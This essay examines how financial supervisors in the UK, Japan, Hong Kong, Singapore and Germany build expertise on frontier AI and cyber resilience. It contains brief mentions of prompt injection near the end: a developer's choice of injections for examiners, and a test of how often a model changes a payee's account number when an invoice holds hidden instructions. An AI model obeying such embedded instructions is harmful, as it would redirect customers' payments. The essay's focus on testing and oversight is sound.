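CMORG published its guidance on frontier AI in early June 2026, listed under 4 June in A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). CMORG warns firms that they may have to repair flaws in days instead of weeks, and sometimes in hours. According to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026), it recommends targeted education for executives and enough training for front-line analysts to judge how serious an alert is. It also wants firms to replace periodic checks with continuous ones, agree emergency repair procedures in advance, and design AI agents to "fail safely". For example, if an agent that blocks suspicious logins loses its connection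 to the customer database, it should alert an employee instead of guessing.

The guidance brings together what authorities and industry bodies had already written. CMORG took the same approach in its 2025 guidance on generative AI, which began with a review of existing advice, according to FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025). Such a compilation helps an insurer with one security manager, who can read one document instead of twenty. But it adds no new evidence about any model, and a recommendation to train analysts is of limited help to a firm that doesn't know what to teach them.

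In July 2026, the Bank of England started a second group, whose members share first-hand experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*, the members are systemically important deposit-takers and market infrastructures in groups with UK headquarters. This excludes insurers, small banks and the UK subsidiaries of foreign banks, which have to rely on the articles the Bank publishes from the discussions.

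The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an early article, is about the "harness", the tools, workflows and controls around a model. Forum members had told the Bank that the harness's design matters as well as access to the model. Suppose two banks use the same model to search their payment software for flaws. The first gives the model the code and receives 300 warnings, most of them false. The second lets the model run the software in an isolated copy of the system and confirm each flaw before reporting it, and receives 40 warnings, nearly all of them real. If the first bank is outside the forum, it could easily conclude from its results that the model is no good.

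The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how UK firms treat customers and markets. After reviewing several firms, it concluded that understanding and acting on a model's findings is more important than the model producing them, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The FCA also suggests that firms consider whether a specialist reviews the findings, but many firms lack such specialists.

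The HKMA's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) gives "information asymmetry" as a main reason for Hong Kong's task force. Developments abroad move so fast that some institutions know much more than others, and the HKMA promises to share the key findings promptly with the wider industry. But the task force's members may only be able to share what they have read with each other unless the group includes someone with access to the restricted models.

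Singapore plans to go further by having a task force test advanced AI tools against new threats, according to MAS and ABS (2026), the country's financial supervisor and banking association. One well-run trial could spare dozens of banks from relying on a vendor's demonstration, provided the task force also publishes the failures. The task force includes no insurers, although insurers hold medical records that criminals want. MAS also planned a separate working group on AI risks other than cyberattacks, which would share knowledge and develop ways of managing AI agents, according to FF News.

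Japan's group was the fastest to publish. It met on 14 May and agreed on a list of measures, which the Financial Services Agency sent to the industry eight days later in *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026), with a guideline of about a month for acting on them. The document says that a single institution can hardly keep up with all the information on frontier AI, and tells firms to collect and share it through industry bodies such as Financials ISAC Japan. It also repeats the UK Institute's caveat about well-defended systems.

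Under the Japanese measures, banks may test patches less thoroughly to install them sooner, but top executives should accept that this may cause more system failures. Banks should also ask whether a vendor has enough staff to patch many customers' systems at the same time. If a vendor with five engineers serves 50 banks, and each bank takes one engineer a day, the last bank will wait ten working days. A bank that read only its own contract would not see this problem, because each contract may promise repairs within three days.

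### When developers do the teaching

It makes sense for Japan to include developers in its working group because they know their models best, but they also sell those models. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026) lists 12 technology companies and only five banks. The chair is the security chief of Mizuho, one of the banks, which is a sensible safeguard (Okasaka, *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*).

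Most of the measures the group produced are ordinary security work and do not favour any seller of AI. One of them is to use cloud-based web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a bank's website, for systems the bank cannot patch quickly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell such firewalls and belong to the group. The advice is standard and may well have come from the banks, but outsiders cannot check because the agency keeps the proceedings secret for security reasons.

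A developer that teaches a course can favour its product in subtler ways. It might show examiners ten prompt injections that its model resists and truthfully explain how it resists them. The examiners would learn about prompt injection but might leave too confident in the model. To prevent this, the organiser could let the developer explain the model but ask someone else to choose the attacks, or have each participant bring one.

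Groups without developers can also have conflicts of interest. Banks help to write CMORG's guidance on how quickly banks should repair flaws, and they have an interest in setting a pace they can manage. The participation of the Bank of England and the National Cyber Security Centre limits this risk. The guidance also discusses repairs within hours, which suggests that the group was not seeking an easy standard.

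### The AI Security Institute and the Bank of England

The Bank of England is better placed than most supervisors to get expert help, because the AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, is part of the British government. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey writes that the Bank is working "at speed" with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. The law firm TLT reports that the Bank will continue to work with the Institute, with a focus on the risks that frontier AI agents may pose to financial stability. The Bank and the Institute have already worked together on a study of the tools that developers build for agents.

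There seems to be no public formal agreement between the Bank and the Institute. The Institute has one with its Australian counterpart to share insights, do joint research and prepare for staff exchanges, according to Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks*. Without a similar public document for the Bank, outsiders cannot tell whether a bank supervisor may ask the Institute to run a particular test, or how long it would take to get an answer.

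The Bank may have arrangements it does not publish. Informal help can also work well, but it often depends on a few people who know one another. Suppose a supervisor needs to know within a week whether a new model can get past the login checks that most UK banks use, and her usual contact at the Institute has left to work for an AI developer. With a written agreement, she would know whom to ask and whether her request takes priority over the Institute's other work.

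### BaFin's inspectors and Project Noor

Mark Branson, president of Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, said a new division would carry out targeted inspections of financial firms, according to The Star's *Germany's finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid 'substantial' AI risks* (2026). BaFin calls these "IT spotlight" inspections, and Crisanto and colleagues write that they take far less time than full reviews. The law firm A&O Shearman describes a wider reorganisation at BaFin from July 2026 that moves supervisory resources towards cyber risk and financial crime.

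Short inspections can teach inspectors a lot. If a full review takes 100 working days and a spotlight inspection takes 20, a team with 1,000 days a year can visit 50 firms instead of ten. An inspector who has asked 50 banks how quickly they install critical patches knows what is normal and will notice an implausible answer. But an inspection limited to patching may miss a serious fault elsewhere.

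Inspecting technology is also different from assessing an AI model. In July, BaFin announced that it would use new powers under the AI Act to examine how banks and insurers use AI in regulated activities, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use*. An inspector can find a late patch by comparing two dates, but needs a suitable sample and some statistics to find out whether a lending model treats self-employed applicants unfairly. Inspectors who are good at checking technology will need training or specialist colleagues to assess AI models.

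Project Noor could give supervisors tools to check for themselves how transparent, fair and robust a firm's AI model is. The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, is building a prototype with the HKMA and the FCA. As of August 2025, the BIS's *Project Noor* described the work as ongoing and reported no results.

The examples in the project description are mortgage approvals, credit card limits and fraud alerts. With such a tool, an examiner could run her own sensitivity analysis on 1,000 mortgage applicants without relying on the bank's explanation. If postcode affected the results much more than income did, she could ask the bank why.

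Summaries of loan files are much harder to test in this way, and the project description does not mention frontier models. Noor is therefore best seen as help with the AI that banks have used for years. Firms remain responsible for explaining their models, and Noor is not meant to set a standard.

### Learning by doing in Hong Kong

In 2024, the HKMA opened a sandbox for generative AI with Cyberport, a government-owned technology park. A sandbox lets firms test a product under supervision before they offer it widely. The first group was ten banks with 15 projects in areas such as risk management, fraud and customer service. The banks could use Cyberport's computers and get the HKMA's comments while they worked.

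Supervisors can learn things in a sandbox that they would miss in an ordinary examination. Suppose a bank tests a tool that summarises reports of suspicious payments, and 12 of 200 summaries leave out the country the money came from. The bank changes its instructions to the model, and the number falls to three. An examiner who visits after the launch will probably see only the second result. A supervisor who followed the trial also knows about the original omissions and can ask the next bank whether it has had the same problem.

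Banks usually apply to join a sandbox, and a bank with nobody to run a trial is unlikely to apply. The sandbox therefore mostly helps institutions that already have some expertise, unless the supervisor publishes the mistakes made in trials in enough detail for others to avoid them. Officials who have spent months improving a bank's tool may also find it hard to criticise later. The HKMA could avoid this potential conflict of interest by sending different staff to examine the tool.

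Crisis exercises are another way of learning by doing, and more banks can take part. Hong Kong planned a first trial, in late 2026, of a new test of how well banks recover from break-ins. The Bank of England will include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Unlike a course, an exercise can also show everyone involved that a bank has a problem, for example if it expected to restore payments in four hours and needed 11.

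### In-house experts or a shared institute

Most authorities lack the resources for both a strong AI team and their other work, so they must decide where their experts should work. Danielsson, director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, argues in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* that the departments responsible for supervision, financial stability and monetary policy should lead on AI rather than leave it to IT, data or innovation units.

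His main concern is that a crisis that once took days could unfold in minutes. Many banks buy similar AI systems from the same few vendors, and those systems monitor one another's trades. If one starts selling, others may treat that as a signal to sell too. To prepare, he wants authorities to connect their own AI directly to the banks' systems, test how those systems would react to a shock, and have emergency lending ready to start automatically. An innovation unit could build the connection, but choosing which shocks to test requires people who understand how banks run short of cash.

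That is a good argument for giving operational departments the lead, but a weaker one for building the technology in-house, as Danielsson largely accepts. Authorities hesitate to put confidential data into commercial systems, especially foreign ones, but he suspects that most lack the money and staff to build systems as good as the private sector's. He suggests working with local vendors, or training a shared model across several authorities without exchanging the underlying data. He thinks nobody could practically reconstruct that data from the shared model. This is too confident, because researchers have extracted training data from other models.

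Danielsson also thinks authorities should stop insisting on explainable models, which he considers a pre-AI concern. He would presumably have doubts about Project Noor. His advice makes more sense for a trading system, where an explanation may arrive after the crisis is over, than for a model that decides mortgage applications. A customer refused a loan wants to know why, and an examiner with a useful explanation can find unfair treatment that overall accuracy figures would not show.

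A shared institute could pay AI specialists more and still cost less in total than separate national teams. If each of the EU's 27 countries hired three specialists for its financial supervisor at €120,000 each, the total would be €9.7 million a year for 27 small teams, none of which could match the salaries or colleagues that a developer offers. A single team of 20 at €200,000 each would cost €4 million a year, and it could negotiate access to restricted models once instead of 27 times.

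Staff turnover is also a greater risk for authorities with few specialists. If each specialist has a 25% chance of leaving in any year and the authority cannot find replacements, an authority with one specialist has a 44% chance of having none after two years. With three specialists the chance is about 8%, and with 20 it is practically zero. Tools can preserve some of what people know. The BIS Innovation Hub is testing AI tools for supervisors in *Project AISE*, and RegTech Analyst's *BIS launches AI toolkit to modernise financial supervision globally* reports that they should help less experienced staff catch up when colleagues leave. But a tool that stores good questions for supervisors to ask is less useful when a new kind of model requires different ones.

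A specialist institute can test a new model within days of getting it, while a supervisor who trains generalists will always be somewhat behind the latest models. But the institute doesn't test the products that individual banks build with the model. If a bank gives its email assistant permission to make payments, only the bank and its examiner are in a position to notice the change.

An institute often needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, so it may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer. It can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to publish its main results whatever they are. A supervisor's experts depend less on developers' goodwill, but they may hope for a job at one of the banks they examine. The supervisor can require a waiting period before they take one.

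Training and shared expertise work best together, because the institute and the supervisor answer different questions. One good team should find out whether a model can take over a badly defended network, then tell the rest, because the answer is the same for every bank. A generalist examiner with some training can investigate how well a particular bank's employees catch the assistant's mistakes, which varies from bank to bank.

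Crisanto and colleagues report that the European Commission plans to set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI, including cybersecurity, in 2027. Financial supervisors will still need at least one or two people who can tell its testers what to test. The testers cannot give a useful answer if a supervisor asks whether a model is "safe for banks", but they can measure how often it changes a payee's account number when an invoice contains hidden instructions. The supervisor should also specify the test conditions, such as 1,000 attempts with the filters that banks normally use.
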